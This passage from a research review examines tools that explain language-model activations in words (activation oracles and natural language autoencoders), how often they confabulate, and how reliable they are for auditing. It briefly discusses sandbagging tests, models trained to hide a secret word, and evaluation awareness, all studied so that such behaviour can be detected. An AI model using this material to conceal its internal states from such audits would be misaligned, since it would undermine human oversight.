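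Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, think that questions in the LatentQA training data often can't be answered from the activations, and suspect that the data may directly reward guessing. In some examples, the oracle receives activations only from the user's message, so it can recover the earlier instruction only if the target model carried it forward into those activations. They don't report what share of the questions is unanswerable, but oracles trained on questions they designed to be answerable did better, which fits their suspicion.

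Predicting the next tokens has the same weakness, because the beginning of a web page rarely determines the next twenty tokens. Bauer and colleagues add that the earlier text provides most of what is needed for a good prediction. Training on this task may therefore teach an oracle to recover the input text (text inversion) rather than to report what the target model is computing.

An oracle can also give a poor answer when it has the relevant information. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on the Qwen models frequently answered "No" regardless of the question. On a test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear, one oracle was right half the time, which is no better than chance. Yet the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated positive cases from negative ones well. In a random pair of one positive and one negative case, the gap favored "Yes" more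 in the positive case about 83% of the time. Someone who read only the oracle's answers would have wrongly concluded that the activations held nothing relevant.

### Claude's guesses as a starting point for NLAs

An NLA needs no questions, because its main training signal is how well the reconstructor can rebuild the activation. The verbalizer has the same architecture as the target model. Its prompt addresses it as "a meticulous AI researcher" and asks for four or five snippets of text describing the activation, which takes the place of one token in the prompt. The reconstructor is a version of the target model that stops at the layer under study. It processes the finished explanation, and a learned linear formula converts its last activation into an estimate of the original. Writing V for the verbalizer, R for the reconstructor and z for the explanation, the loss is the expected squared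 distance between the activation and the estimate:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

To make the number easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄. The result is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

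If guessing the average gave an error of 0.8 and the NLA's error was 0.2, the FVE would be 0.75. The NLAs in the study reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

Training for reconstruction from the outset didn't work well. An untrained verbalizer had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, and its output was nonsense. So the researchers begin with a supervised warm start. They cut passages off at random points, save the target model's activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 write a short analysis of each passage. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's analysis from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, this stage uses about 500,000 passages. It brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

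Claude's task is to list the four or five most important features a language model would use to predict what follows the passage, rather than to write an ordinary summary. Claude should focus on what the model must be "thinking about" where the text stops, and is encouraged to quote specific examples. The features suggested in the prompt range from unclosed brackets to genre, and the last item must describe the very end of the passage.

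Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". They wanted the verbalizer to start close to its eventual task, and they accept that the method introduces unknown biases. To limit these, they used mostly ordinary text instead of chats, so that Claude wouldn't second-guess an assistant's thoughts. They didn't carefully study whether this helped.

One passage in the paper describes a purge at the Korean court in 1519 and breaks off inside the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude's explanation includes the need to complete the title, which almost any language model would represent in some form. It also includes a suggestion that the account of the next day's cabinet meeting will contain dialogue. Claude had no access to the target model's activation, so this suggestion is a guess about another network, but the verbalizer is trained on it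 as a correct answer.

Claude also had far more information than the verbalizer. It saw the whole passage and could note that the full title had appeared twice before, whereas the verbalizer gets a single activation from the last token. During the warm start, the verbalizer has to reproduce such counts, dates and quotations whether or not the activation retained them. When a detail is missing, the verbalizer, like the oracles, can at best write a likely one. A model that has learned to quote texts it doesn't have can be expected to make errors like the phrase about a white jacket that an NLA "quoted" from the couplet prompt.

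### A reward for rebuilding the activation

The warm start leads into reinforcement learning, in which the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation and the reconstructor turns each into an estimate. Bazzani and Mossing, who followed the recipe on a smaller open model, used groups of eight. Training then makes the explanations that led to better estimates more likely and the others less likely. Leaving out a logarithm that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues apply to the error, the verbalizer's objective is to maximise

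$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\left[\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot\mid h)}\left[-\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(V(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,V_0(\cdot \mid h)\big)\right]$$

The last term penalizes the verbalizer for drifting from V₀, its state after the warm start. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far its word probabilities have moved since then, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains to predict the original activations from the verbalizer's latest explanations.

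Šekrst and Geld describe the penalty as a guard against a hidden code. But the penalty also preserves the habit of adding specific details, because it keeps the explainer close to V₀, which learned to imitate Claude's guesses.

The reconstruction reward does little to remove that habit. Suppose an activation encodes that a passage is about a Joseon king but not which one. The verbalizer could write "a king" or pick a name at random. A random name carries no information about the activation, so the reconstructor, which trains on these explanations, will learn to ignore it. The explanation with the invented name then gets the same reward as the one without it.

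A false detail can even receive a higher reward than no detail. Lek and colleagues point out that the reward favours any text that helps recover the activation, whether or not the source supports its claims. For example, naming the wrong Joseon king still identifies the dynasty, which helps if nothing else in the explanation does. An invention lowers the reward only when it moves the estimate away from the activation, as a remark about cake recipes would in this case. This would explain the finding that most of an NLA's false claims are related to the context. Training removes the irrelevant ones but puts little pressure on the rest. Bazzani and Mossing had to add a separate reward for true claims, judged by another language model.

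### When the question supplies the answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also turned their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 into an activation oracle by training verbalizers from several points in its development on the LatentQA questions. Small changes in wording moved the scores by about 10% in either direction. One test concerned sandbagging, or deliberately giving a worse answer than one could. The researchers could ask "Why did the assistant answer with this?" or "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question names a motive, so the oracle can agree with it without using the activation.

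A clearer question may draw out more of what the activation holds, so a shift in scores doesn't prove that the oracle is inventing its answers. Bauer and colleagues found that rewording affected the accuracy of yes-or-no answers much more than the oracle's underlying scores for "Yes" and "No". So part of the effect comes from how an oracle turns information into an answer.

The same sandbagging test produced another error that is harder to excuse. On a query about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle explained that users had chosen the name "C4YOURSELF" because it was "sticky" in their minds, though the query had nothing to do with brand names. The oracle was asked for a reason and supplied one, much as the split-brain patient did when asked about the shovel. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that their simple training recipe, with its single set of questions, probably made both problems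 worse. Some oracles in the same experiments failed in the opposite way. After millions of exercises in reproducing the preceding text, they ignored the question on one test and kept reproducing text.

Researchers can cancel out some cues by varying the question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an oracle that was asked whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. Because an oracle may favour whichever option comes last, the researchers asked the question in both orders and averaged the difference between the scores. This removes the effect of the order, but the question still assumes that the model has a belief on the subject. To test that assumption, they would also need to ask the oracle the same question about activations from texts where the issue never arises.

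### Do unprompted statements carry more weight?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that they do. In the case where Claude answered an English prompt in Russian, an oracle could have guessed a plausible answer if asked whether the model represented the user as Russian. The NLA was given no such question, yet its explanations kept mentioning Russian.

One way to test the argument is to write down what makes a statement S good evidence:

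$$\text{weight of } S = \frac{P(\text{explainer produces } S \mid \text{the model represents } S)}{P(\text{explainer produces } S \mid \text{the model does not})}$$

A leading question can make the bottom number large, because an oracle that tends to agree will produce S either way. Without the question, an explainer could write thousands of other things, so it should rarely mention Russian by chance. The language-switching cases support this. In five transcripts, each switching to a different language, the NLA consistently mentioned the right language well before the switch and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

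But an NLA's statement is not reliable just because no question prompted it. The activation carries the subject of the conversation, which is itself a cue, and the warm start taught the verbalizer to write what a model would plausibly be thinking about that subject. Lek and colleagues found that most claims in the explanations from four publicly released NLAs had no support in the source text, even though no question had prompted them.

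People also tend to notice the striking statements among many dull ones. If 1% of explanations mentioned a safety test for no good reason, and these errors were independent, an auditor who read 50 explanations from one transcript would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 explanations from each of 50 ordinary coding transcripts and used a language model to look for signs that Claude believed it was being tested. It flagged only two transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. The other 48 transcripts, with 2,400 explanations in total, produced no false alarms.

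That rate is low, but ordinary coding sessions don't look like tests. A useful comparison for the blackmail scenario would be conversations that look just as contrived but that the model takes to be real. If an NLA wrote "constructed scenario" about those too, the phrase would be weak evidence, even if it was spontaneous. The argument is therefore stronger for statements that the context gives little reason to expect, such as the one about Russian, than for statements that any reader of the transcript might have made. An oracle's answer can also be good evidence, provided researchers have asked the same question about many other activations and know how often the oracle wrongly gives that answer.

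## Does the explainer report the target model's knowledge or its own?

An explainer can answer correctly from its own general knowledge, as in the example of Alice's country of origin, and a test that only counts correct answers won't detect this. Millicent Li and colleagues therefore designed experiments to separate the explainer's knowledge from the target's. They tested Patchscopes and an explainer trained on the LatentQA questions, using Llama 3.1 and Ministral models with about eight billion parameters each. In most experiments, each model explained the activations of a copy of itself.

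### Answering without the activations

The researchers began with a general knowledge test that earlier papers had used to evaluate explainers. The target model reads a snippet such as "The iPhone 4s can also run iOS", and the explainer has to name the company behind the product. Other questions ask for a country's currency, a dish's country, a star's constellation, or an athlete's sport or position. As a baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the snippet and the question as text, with no activations.

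On Llama, this text-only baseline averaged 64%, the same as the trained explainer. Patchscopes averaged 38%, even though the researchers again counted a correct answer at any layer as a success. Its average rose to 49% when they ran the same jobs one after another instead of in parallel, so the exact figure is not very reliable. On Ministral, the baseline did better than both methods, averaging 68%, compared with 61% for the trained explainer and 27% for Patchscopes.

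The trained explainer did use the activations. It was not given the snippet, so it must have extracted from the activations at least that the subject was an iPhone. The test can't show whether it extracted anything more.

The baseline also isn't a fully independent comparison, because it is a copy of the target and computes much the same activations when it reads the snippet. Bauer and colleagues make this point about a similar comparison, in which they trained a copy of the target on the oracle's exercises but gave it the preceding text instead of activations. The copy performed about as well as the oracle, though they ran the comparison only once, early in the project, and don't regard it as strong evidence. They argue that if the result held on every task, oracles would still be useful for finding out what one activation contains or for auditing a different model, but would be no better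 for monitoring than a model that reads the text.

### Recovering the text first

To test whether text inversion could account for the scores, Millicent Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from activations at layer 15. When it received the activations for every token, as the trained explainer did, it reproduced the snippets almost word for word. A Llama model given only these reconstructions averaged 64% on the questions, again level with the trained explainer.

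Patchscopes gets a single activation, and text reconstructed from one activation was much rougher. The phrase "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". The reconstruction kept the year and the kind of place but invented the name, much as NLA explanations give wrong surnames. Even so, answers based on the better set of reconstructions scored about 30% on average, against 38% for Patchscopes. When the researchers restricted Patchscopes to one layer as well, the reconstructions did better on five of the six kinds of question.

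Text inversion alone can produce scores like these, but this doesn't prove that explainers work that way. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* makes the stronger claim that many apparent successes of publicly released oracles come from paraphrasing text near the activation. It also warns that an oracle, being a capable language model, can sometimes answer using its own abilities.

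One response is to recover the input from the activation as text that users can inspect. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), one model turns an activation into text, and a second model answers questions from that text without access to the activation or the original input. But the second model can still draw on its own general knowledge, and a method that aims to recover the input is poorly suited to finding what the target model added to it.

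Bauer and colleagues instead test whether an oracle's answers depend on anything beyond the tokens themselves. They give it activations from identical tokens that followed different earlier texts. If its answers stay the same, the oracle is probably relying only on the tokens. Different answers show that the activations contributed something more, although that could still be a reconstruction of the earlier text.

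### PersonaQA

A better test needs facts that the target has learned but the explainer hasn't, and that don't appear in the input. Millicent Li and colleagues created such facts with PersonaQA, a dataset about 72 fictional people. Each persona has a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews about each persona, and the researchers trained the target, but not the explainer, on these texts.

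The target then read only "My name is" and the persona's name. The explainer received the resulting activations and had to complete phrases such as "The country of origin for". The dataset has three versions that differ in which models could contain the answer.

| Version | Example | What could produce the right country | Trained explainer's accuracy on country (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan, likes cricket | the target's training, or a guess from the name | 72% |
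| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, from France, likes skiing | the target's training, or a lucky guess | 3% |
| Invented | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria, likes Zephyrball | the target's training only | 0% |

In the stereotyped version, the attributes suit the name, so a guess based on the name matches the target's knowledge. The 72% accuracy is less impressive given that the text-only baseline, which had no information about these people, reached 36%. The baseline was also at a disadvantage because its answers often reached the 20-token limit before naming a country.

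Shuffling the attributes among the personas makes the target's knowledge conflict with what the explainer would guess from the name. The target has learned that Aziz is from France, while the name suggests Pakistan. An explainer can still guess correctly, because France is a real country that a model might name anyway. Patchscopes, for example, scored 24% on sports and 27% on board games in this version, but a Llama model with no activations and the same number of attempts scored 19% on both. The version with invented attributes also rules out lucky guesses, since no model would come up with Veloria by chance. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes in that version.

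When the trained explainer was wrong about a shuffled persona, it gave the country from the original, stereotyped version 94% of the time. Someone asking it where the target placed Mohammad Aziz would have heard "Pakistan", in the same form as a correct answer. Ministral's results fell in the same way, from 100% to 1% to zero.

The 94% could also reflect what was in the target's activations. Before its extra training, the target had the usual associations with the name, and learning about one particular Mohammad Aziz probably didn't erase them. The activations may still have encoded an association with Pakistan. If so, the explainer described the activations correctly but was wrong about what the target had learned.

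### Unread or absent?

The zeros for the invented personas are ambiguous too. The target had learned many of the facts, scoring 86% on countries and between 50% and 92% on the other attributes when given fill-in-the-blank prompts. But a model stores such facts in its weights, and they appear in its activations only if something in the input triggers them. "My name is Gravos Brixuna" does little to trigger a favourite board game. If the fact wasn't in the activations, no explainer could have read it there, and the explainer should not have answered.

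Vocabulary may also have been a problem, because the explainer had never seen the words "Veloria" and "Zephyrball". Even if the activations represented Veloria, the explainer would have had to spell out the name from a direction it had never learned to associate with any word.

In a follow-up experiment on Llama, Millicent Li and colleagues made a larger invented world with 200 personas but no more than ten possible answers for each attribute. They trained the explainer on the biographies of some personas and tested it on others that only the target had been trained on. Its accuracy averaged 24% across the six attributes. The researchers took this as a sign that an explainer may need to share the target's knowledge to describe it.

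But the explainer had learned the invented world's countries, dishes and sports, not the facts about the people in the test. That gave it a short list of answers to guess from, and perhaps also the words it needed to read the activations. The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the attribute directly from an activation and has no general knowledge. The probe averaged 25% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing among ten equally common answers, so the activations probably did contain some information about the attributes. The evidence is thin, however, because the probe was tested on only 40 people and got about ten right, where chance would give four.

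### When the explainer knows more than the target

The researchers then reversed the arrangement, training the explainer on the invented world and using an ordinary Llama model with no knowledge of that world as the target. When asked about the target's activations, the explainer still gave the invented world's answer 12% of the time for country and 45% of the time for food, and averaged 27% across the six attributes. Millicent Li and colleagues argue that an explainer that translated the activations faithfully would have scored zero.

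An explainer that always answers, rather than sometimes reporting that it found nothing, will be right at least 10% of the time if it has learned at most ten possible answers and guesses evenly among them. Patchscopes averaged 37%, but its chance level is higher than 10% because it gets an attempt at every layer. The scores don't look like simple recall either. In a direct test before it learned to read activations, the explainer knew 97% of the favourite sports it had trained on, but in this experiment it named only 26% correctly. The correct answers were probably a mixture of recall and luck, and the experiment doesn't show how much of each. The researchers could have measured the chance level by asking the same explainer the same questions without activations, as they had done with Llama for the shuffled personas.

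The main conclusion doesn't depend on that proportion. This target had no knowledge of the invented world, so any answer that attributed such knowledge to it was a confabulation, even if it matched the answer key. The trained explainer averaged 24% when only the target knew the people in question and 27% when only the explainer did, so an auditor could not have determined from accuracy alone which model the facts came from.

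### Does broader training help?

These explainers were small, and their training covered only one kind of question. Karvonen and colleagues used the shuffled version of PersonaQA to test oracles with more varied training, including some built on larger models. The original dataset wasn't public, so they rebuilt it with 100 personas and guidance from its creators. They trained each oracle on activations from the original model and then applied it, without further training, to a copy that had learned about the personas.

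On the open models, accuracy on open-ended questions rose from about 5% with no oracle training to about 14% with the full training mixture. Accuracy reached 35% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, but adding more kinds of training made no clear difference for that model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Claude may have absorbed the facts differently, or that differences in how they trained its oracle may explain the result.

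Even 35% is far from reliable, but it is hard to explain by guessing, because shuffling had made the names useless as clues and a given answer often applied to only three to five of the 100 personas. At least some of the oracles were therefore reporting facts that were in neither the input nor their own training. Their success at naming secret words in the game of Taboo also supports this conclusion.

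Nobody knows how high a perfect oracle would have scored. The targets answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly, such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?", but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where guessing would score 50%. Knowledge that depends so much on the form of the question may not appear in the activations for a name alone. But the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better on the yes-or-no questions than the targets did, so some of these facts may have been present in a form that the target couldn't use.

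### Do models explain themselves best?

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against using an unrelated model as the explainer to avoid errors that shared knowledge might cause. It tests the "privileged access hypothesis", which holds that a model trained to explain its own internal computations does so more accurately than a different model trained to explain the same computations. Here "its own" means those of the model before this training, since the training changes it.

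The correct answers came from experiments on the target. In one task, researchers ran the target on a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with ones from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the output changed and to what. The explainer had to predict the result. Qwen3-8B predicted its own results exactly 64% of the time, compared with 54% for a Llama model trained on the same task. In another task, the target answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint, such as "Hint: B", and the explainer had to predict what would happen without the hint. Qwen scored 83% on itself and Llama 58%. Before training, Qwen scored 5% and 9% on the two tasks.

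The explainer could have produced the hint result without reading any activations. It received the question and the hint as text. As a copy of Qwen, it also tends to choose the same answers, so it could predict Qwen's answer by working out its own. Shared knowledge casts doubt on the PersonaQA results, but it helps the explainer here because the two models agree.

Another task shows more directly what helps an explainer read activations. The researchers gave the explainer a direction from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and asked what kind of input the direction responds to. The table gives two kinds of score, each out of 100. The first measures how closely descriptions of isolated features matched reference descriptions, and the second measures how well descriptions of whole activations predicted where the target would respond.

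| Explainer | Isolated features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (same as target) | 76 | 50 |
| Llama 3 8B (previous version) | 77 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 77 | 47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after aligning its activations with the target's | 74 | 34 |

The previous version of Llama did about as well as the target itself, while a much larger Llama did badly until the researchers trained a conversion between the two models' activations. Belinda Li and colleagues conclude that performance depends on how similar the explainer's activations are to the target's. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) infers from this that self-explanation of this kind isn't evidence of introspection, since a model naturally works in its own format and any other model first has to learn to translate it.

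The evidence is more divided when models explain their own behaviour in words, without an explainer that reads activations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers predict its behaviour better than explanations from other model families that gave the same answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained a Qwen and a Llama model on the same data about both models, and each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Barez and colleagues cite a similar negative result, in which models were no better at judging their own sampling temperature (which controls how random their output is) than other models' temperature.

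### Choosing an explainer

A copy of the target is still the natural starting point for an explainer that reads activations, and it also needs much less training. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final performance in explaining itself, depending on the measure. Qwen, explaining Llama, reached 24% to 66% of its final performance, which was lower than Llama's.

An explainer from another model family may also fail in a way that isn't obvious. Millicent Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, and its accuracy on currencies was zero, compared with 79% for a Llama explainer. Given activations from a snippet about paella and the Balearic Islands, it generated a normal sentence stating that the dish came from Japan. They chose this example because it was a failure, and they say better training might help.

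A copy shares the target's knowledge, so a correct answer about something both models know could have come from either. An auditor who wants to know what a model learned in later training can largely avoid this problem by building the explainer from the version before that training, as Karvonen and colleagues did. The earlier version can't know the new facts, so if it reports one correctly, it must have either read the activations or guessed. The close scores within the Llama family suggest that using an earlier version reduces accuracy only slightly.

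Training this explainer further on the altered target's activations can make it worse at reporting what the target knows. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested this with Taboo models built on Qwen3-8B. For models trained only to give hints about a secret word, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time. The rate fell to 35% for an oracle trained on the Taboo model itself and 71% for oracles trained on Taboo models with other secret words. A probe could still find the word inside the failing oracle, so the oracle had received the information but did not report it. This is probably because the word was in the background of every training example but was never the answer, so the oracle learned to disregard it. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse to discuss their secret.

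Building the explainer from an earlier version of the target makes its correct answers more informative, but it can still invent answers. The explainer that placed Mohammad Aziz in Pakistan also had no knowledge of the target's extra training. For facts learned during a model's original training, there is usually no earlier version that lacks the fact but has similar activations. For these facts, Millicent Li and colleagues suggest looking for inputs to which the target and the explainer give different answers. If the explainer switches to the target's answer when given the target's activations, that is evidence that it is reading them.

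## How often are explanations false, and which claims fail?

An explainer's errors are easiest to count when its claims are about the input text, because anyone can check them against it. When researchers checked NLAs this way, most of the specific claims were false or unsupported. But the same explanations usually convey the subject of the text well enough for a reader to work out what comes next.

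### Counting false claims

An explanation may name the right subject but the wrong person, so researchers have a language model, the judge, grade each claim separately. Lek and colleagues require their judge to quote its evidence whenever it labels a claim as supported or contradicted. The judge accepts reasonable inferences from the text, and it does not grade predictions about later text or claims about hidden computation.

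For example, one explanation gave three wrong names for Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. Lek and colleagues report that the judge flagged the invented names as contradicted, and the other verdicts in this table follow from their rules.

| Claim in the explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The final clause gives the man's actual name. | supported |
| The name is Kristopher Ellis. | contradicted |
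| His last name is Scott Gellell. | contradicted |
| The name is Tracy Ellzell. | contradicted |
| A full stop or a continuation must follow. | not assessed, because it predicts later text |

The false-claim rate, which Lek and colleagues call assertion risk, is then

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{unsupported} + \text{contradicted}}{\text{supported} + \text{unsupported} + \text{contradicted}} = \frac{0 + 3}{1 + 0 + 3} = 75\%$$

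This rate depends on how the judge divides the text into claims. It would be 50% if the judge treated the three names as one claim, and 100% if the judge didn't list the first claim separately. Lek and colleagues therefore also measure the share of the explanation's tokens in failed claims, which depends less on how the text is divided.

The false-claim rate also depends on how a study counts claims that the source text neither confirms nor contradicts. Suppose a text confirms two claims, contradicts one and doesn't address seven. Counting those seven as false gives a rate of 80%, while leaving them out gives 33%. Bazzani and Mossing have their judge separate claims about the text from predictions of how it continues and claims that nobody could check, and they grade only the claims about the text. Rates from different teams are therefore hard to compare, and are most useful for comparing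 explainers graded by the same judge.

### Themes, names and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims and sort them by how specific they were. They say Haiku was generally reliable but sometimes put claims in the wrong category.

| Kind of claim | Example of the kind | Share that the text supported |
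|---|---|---|
| Theme | The content concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty. | about 64% |
| Named entity | The text mentions a Korean historical figure named Jungjong. | about 28% |
| Specific detail | The text contains a particular quotation. | about 24% |

An explanation from Bazzani and Mossing's NLA for a small Qwen model has the same pattern. The source text announces an event run by a Korean language programme, with Cornell gift cards for the winner. The explanation correctly says that somebody is promoting Korean language and culture at an American university, and it nearly quotes the last few words. But it places the event at UC Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago.

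Themes are right more often partly because they are broad. Many more texts concern Korean history than mention one particular king, so even a careless guess at a theme is more likely to be right. Luck can't explain most of the 64%, though, because a theme picked at random would rarely fit a given text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sensibly recommend reading explanations for their themes, but a reader who believed every theme would still be wrong about a third of the time.

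The researchers also give more weight to claims that recur. To test this approach, they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often claims made at the final token had also appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, as one would expect if the NLA makes up its details afresh each time. If it picked a king at random from 20 candidates, two explanations would name the same king only 5% of the time, whereas a king that the activations identified should recur.

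The rule fails when one guess is much more likely than the others. An explainer that infers a country from a name, like the one that placed Mohammad Aziz in Pakistan, would probably make the same inference at every token. Some true claims also appear only briefly. Bazzani and Mossing applied NLAs to Taboo models, and the explanations revealed the secret word far more often at the start of the model's reply than elsewhere. But in passages where Qwen had made up a fact, explanations from anywhere in the passage were about equally likely to mention the invention. So failure to recur is weak evidence against a claim unless there is reason to expect the information at many tokens.

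### How an explanation can be mostly false and still useful

Lek and colleagues evaluated four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models. They used one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as the judge in three separate roles. The source-support judge compares the explanation's claims with the text, as in the Jonn Hart example. The utility judge receives only the explanation and answers questions about the text or picks the text's true continuation from ten candidates. The writing judge also receives only the explanation and counts defects such as unfinished sentences, filler and contradictory statements, like the three names.

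| NLA for | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Tokens in those claims | True continuation chosen | Questions about the text answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% | 82.7% |

These results are compatible because choosing between ten continuations takes little information. Suppose a text describes a purge at the Korean court, and the explanation names the wrong king, gives the wrong year and cites a chronicle that the text never mentions. All three claims fail, but a reader can still infer from them that the text is about the Korean court, and can easily pick the right continuation if the other nine are about other topics.

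The scoring rules widen the gap because the source-support judge doesn't assess predictions. An NLA explanation usually ends by describing the last token and what should come after it, which is the most useful part for picking a continuation. A correct prediction therefore improves the utility score without lowering the false-claim rate. Lek and colleagues also measured the two scores on different texts, using the texts from their classification tasks for false claims and 500 other documents for continuations.

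They designed a harder test to find out whether explanations convey more than the subject. It pairs similar texts that give opposite answers to the same question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The judge answers "Who lent the book?" once with the explanation of the right text and once with the explanation of its near-twin. The score compares the probabilities that it gives to the correct answer y:

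$$\text{separation} = \log \frac{p(y \mid \text{explanation of the right text})}{p(y \mid \text{explanation of the near-twin})}$$

An explanation that said only that somebody lent a book would score zero. In the NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained themselves, the average score started between about 0.6 and 1.1 and rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 within a few hundred updates, so the explanations came to carry specific information. But most of the score reflected how badly the near-twin's explanation misled the judge. Late in training, the right explanation raised the log-probability of the correct answer by only 0.31 to 0.49 compared with having no explanation. A judge that starts at even odds would then typically give the correct answer a probability of 68% to 82%. That is clearly better than guessing, but much less impressive than choosing the right continuation 98% of the time.

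Denamganaï found a similar contrast in an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using the reconstructor to score competing explanations of an activation. The NLA's own explanation scored higher than explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than a copy with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", only 60% of the time, and with just 35 conversations this could be chance. The test assumes the NLA's own explanation is true, which is generous given the 92.6% in the table. Replacing an already false claim with another falsehood shouldn't change the score much, so the 60% may understate how well the method would separate true claims from false ones.

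### Does training make explanations less accurate?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the false-claim rate stayed roughly flat while they trained NLAs for three Claude models. Lek and colleagues followed the same recipe on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and found that the rate rose as reconstruction improved.

Their headline evidence is a correlation of between 0.78 and 0.96 between the fraction of variance explained (FVE) and what they call a confabulation index. But half of the index measures bad writing:

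$$I(t) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{R(t)}{R(0)} + \frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right]$$

After the warm start, the number of writing defects per explanation rose by 0.7 to 1.0, to around 1.5, so it at least roughly doubled. The false-claim rate was already so high at the end of the warm start that it could not have grown by even half. Most of the rise in the index must therefore come from the increase in writing defects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw writing quality fall steadily.

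The disagreement over false claims is smaller than the correlations suggest, but it remains. Lek and colleagues plot the false-claim rate separately, and across the three models, both that rate and the share of tokens in false claims rose by up to 11 percentage points. Lek and colleagues also cite independent training runs in which an NLA's claims became less plausible over time.

Bazzani and Mossing's results don't quite match either account. Scores on all their evaluations, including the accuracy of claims about the text, improved sharply over the first 100 updates. After that, some kept improving and others stalled or declined.

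The teams used different target models and judges. Lek and colleagues also had a Qwen model write the explanations for the warm start, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude. Any of these differences could matter, and so could a change in the mixture of claims. With the accuracy figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an NLA that started with equal numbers of themes and details would be right 44% of the time. If training then shifted the mixture to one theme for every three details, accuracy would fall to 34%, even though the NLA had become no worse at either. The false-claim rate may therefore rise because explanations include more details, and it may stay flat even when the NLA has improved somewhat at themes or details.

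For someone using an NLA, how often it confabulates matters more than how that rate changes during training. Confabulation didn't decline in the training runs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues or those of Lek and colleagues, so training for longer is not a promising remedy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had reason to expect a decline, because deleting true claims from an explanation harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones.

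### Vague answers

Activation oracles often give answers too general to be proved wrong, a failure that a false-claim rate doesn't capture. Bauer and colleagues set out to reduce both this vagueness and outright invention, which had caused problems in earlier tests of publicly released oracles. In those tests, researchers questioned an oracle about Qwen3-32B's reasoning on 33 problems in mathematics, physics and logic, and a judge classed about half of its 77 answers as vague or generic.

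The oracle's fabrications in these tests resembled those of NLAs. When the target was counting circular arrangements of plates, the oracle described arranging the letters of "BANANA", a standard exercise in the same branch of mathematics. On arithmetic problems, it repeatedly gave 10 and 12 as the answer, including when the correct answer was −8369.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that many of the oracle's wrong answers repeat a word from the question, such as "secret", or from the text that the target was processing, such as "password". Repeating a word from the text shows that the oracle read something from the activations, but it doesn't answer the question.

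It is hard to reduce vagueness and confabulation at the same time. An oracle can avoid false claims by giving vague explanations such as "the model is working through a problem", but it will sometimes be wrong if it names the problem. When Bauer and colleagues replaced the question-and-answer data used in training, the new oracle gave more specific answers, but its measured hallucination rate initially rose. They attribute this to the oracle making more claims that a judge could fault. Bazzani and Mossing found that penalising an NLA for false claims throughout training made its explanations vaguer.

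A fair score would give credit for how much a true claim rules out. Denamganaï defines the informativeness of a claim c as

$$I(c) = -\log \mu(c)$$

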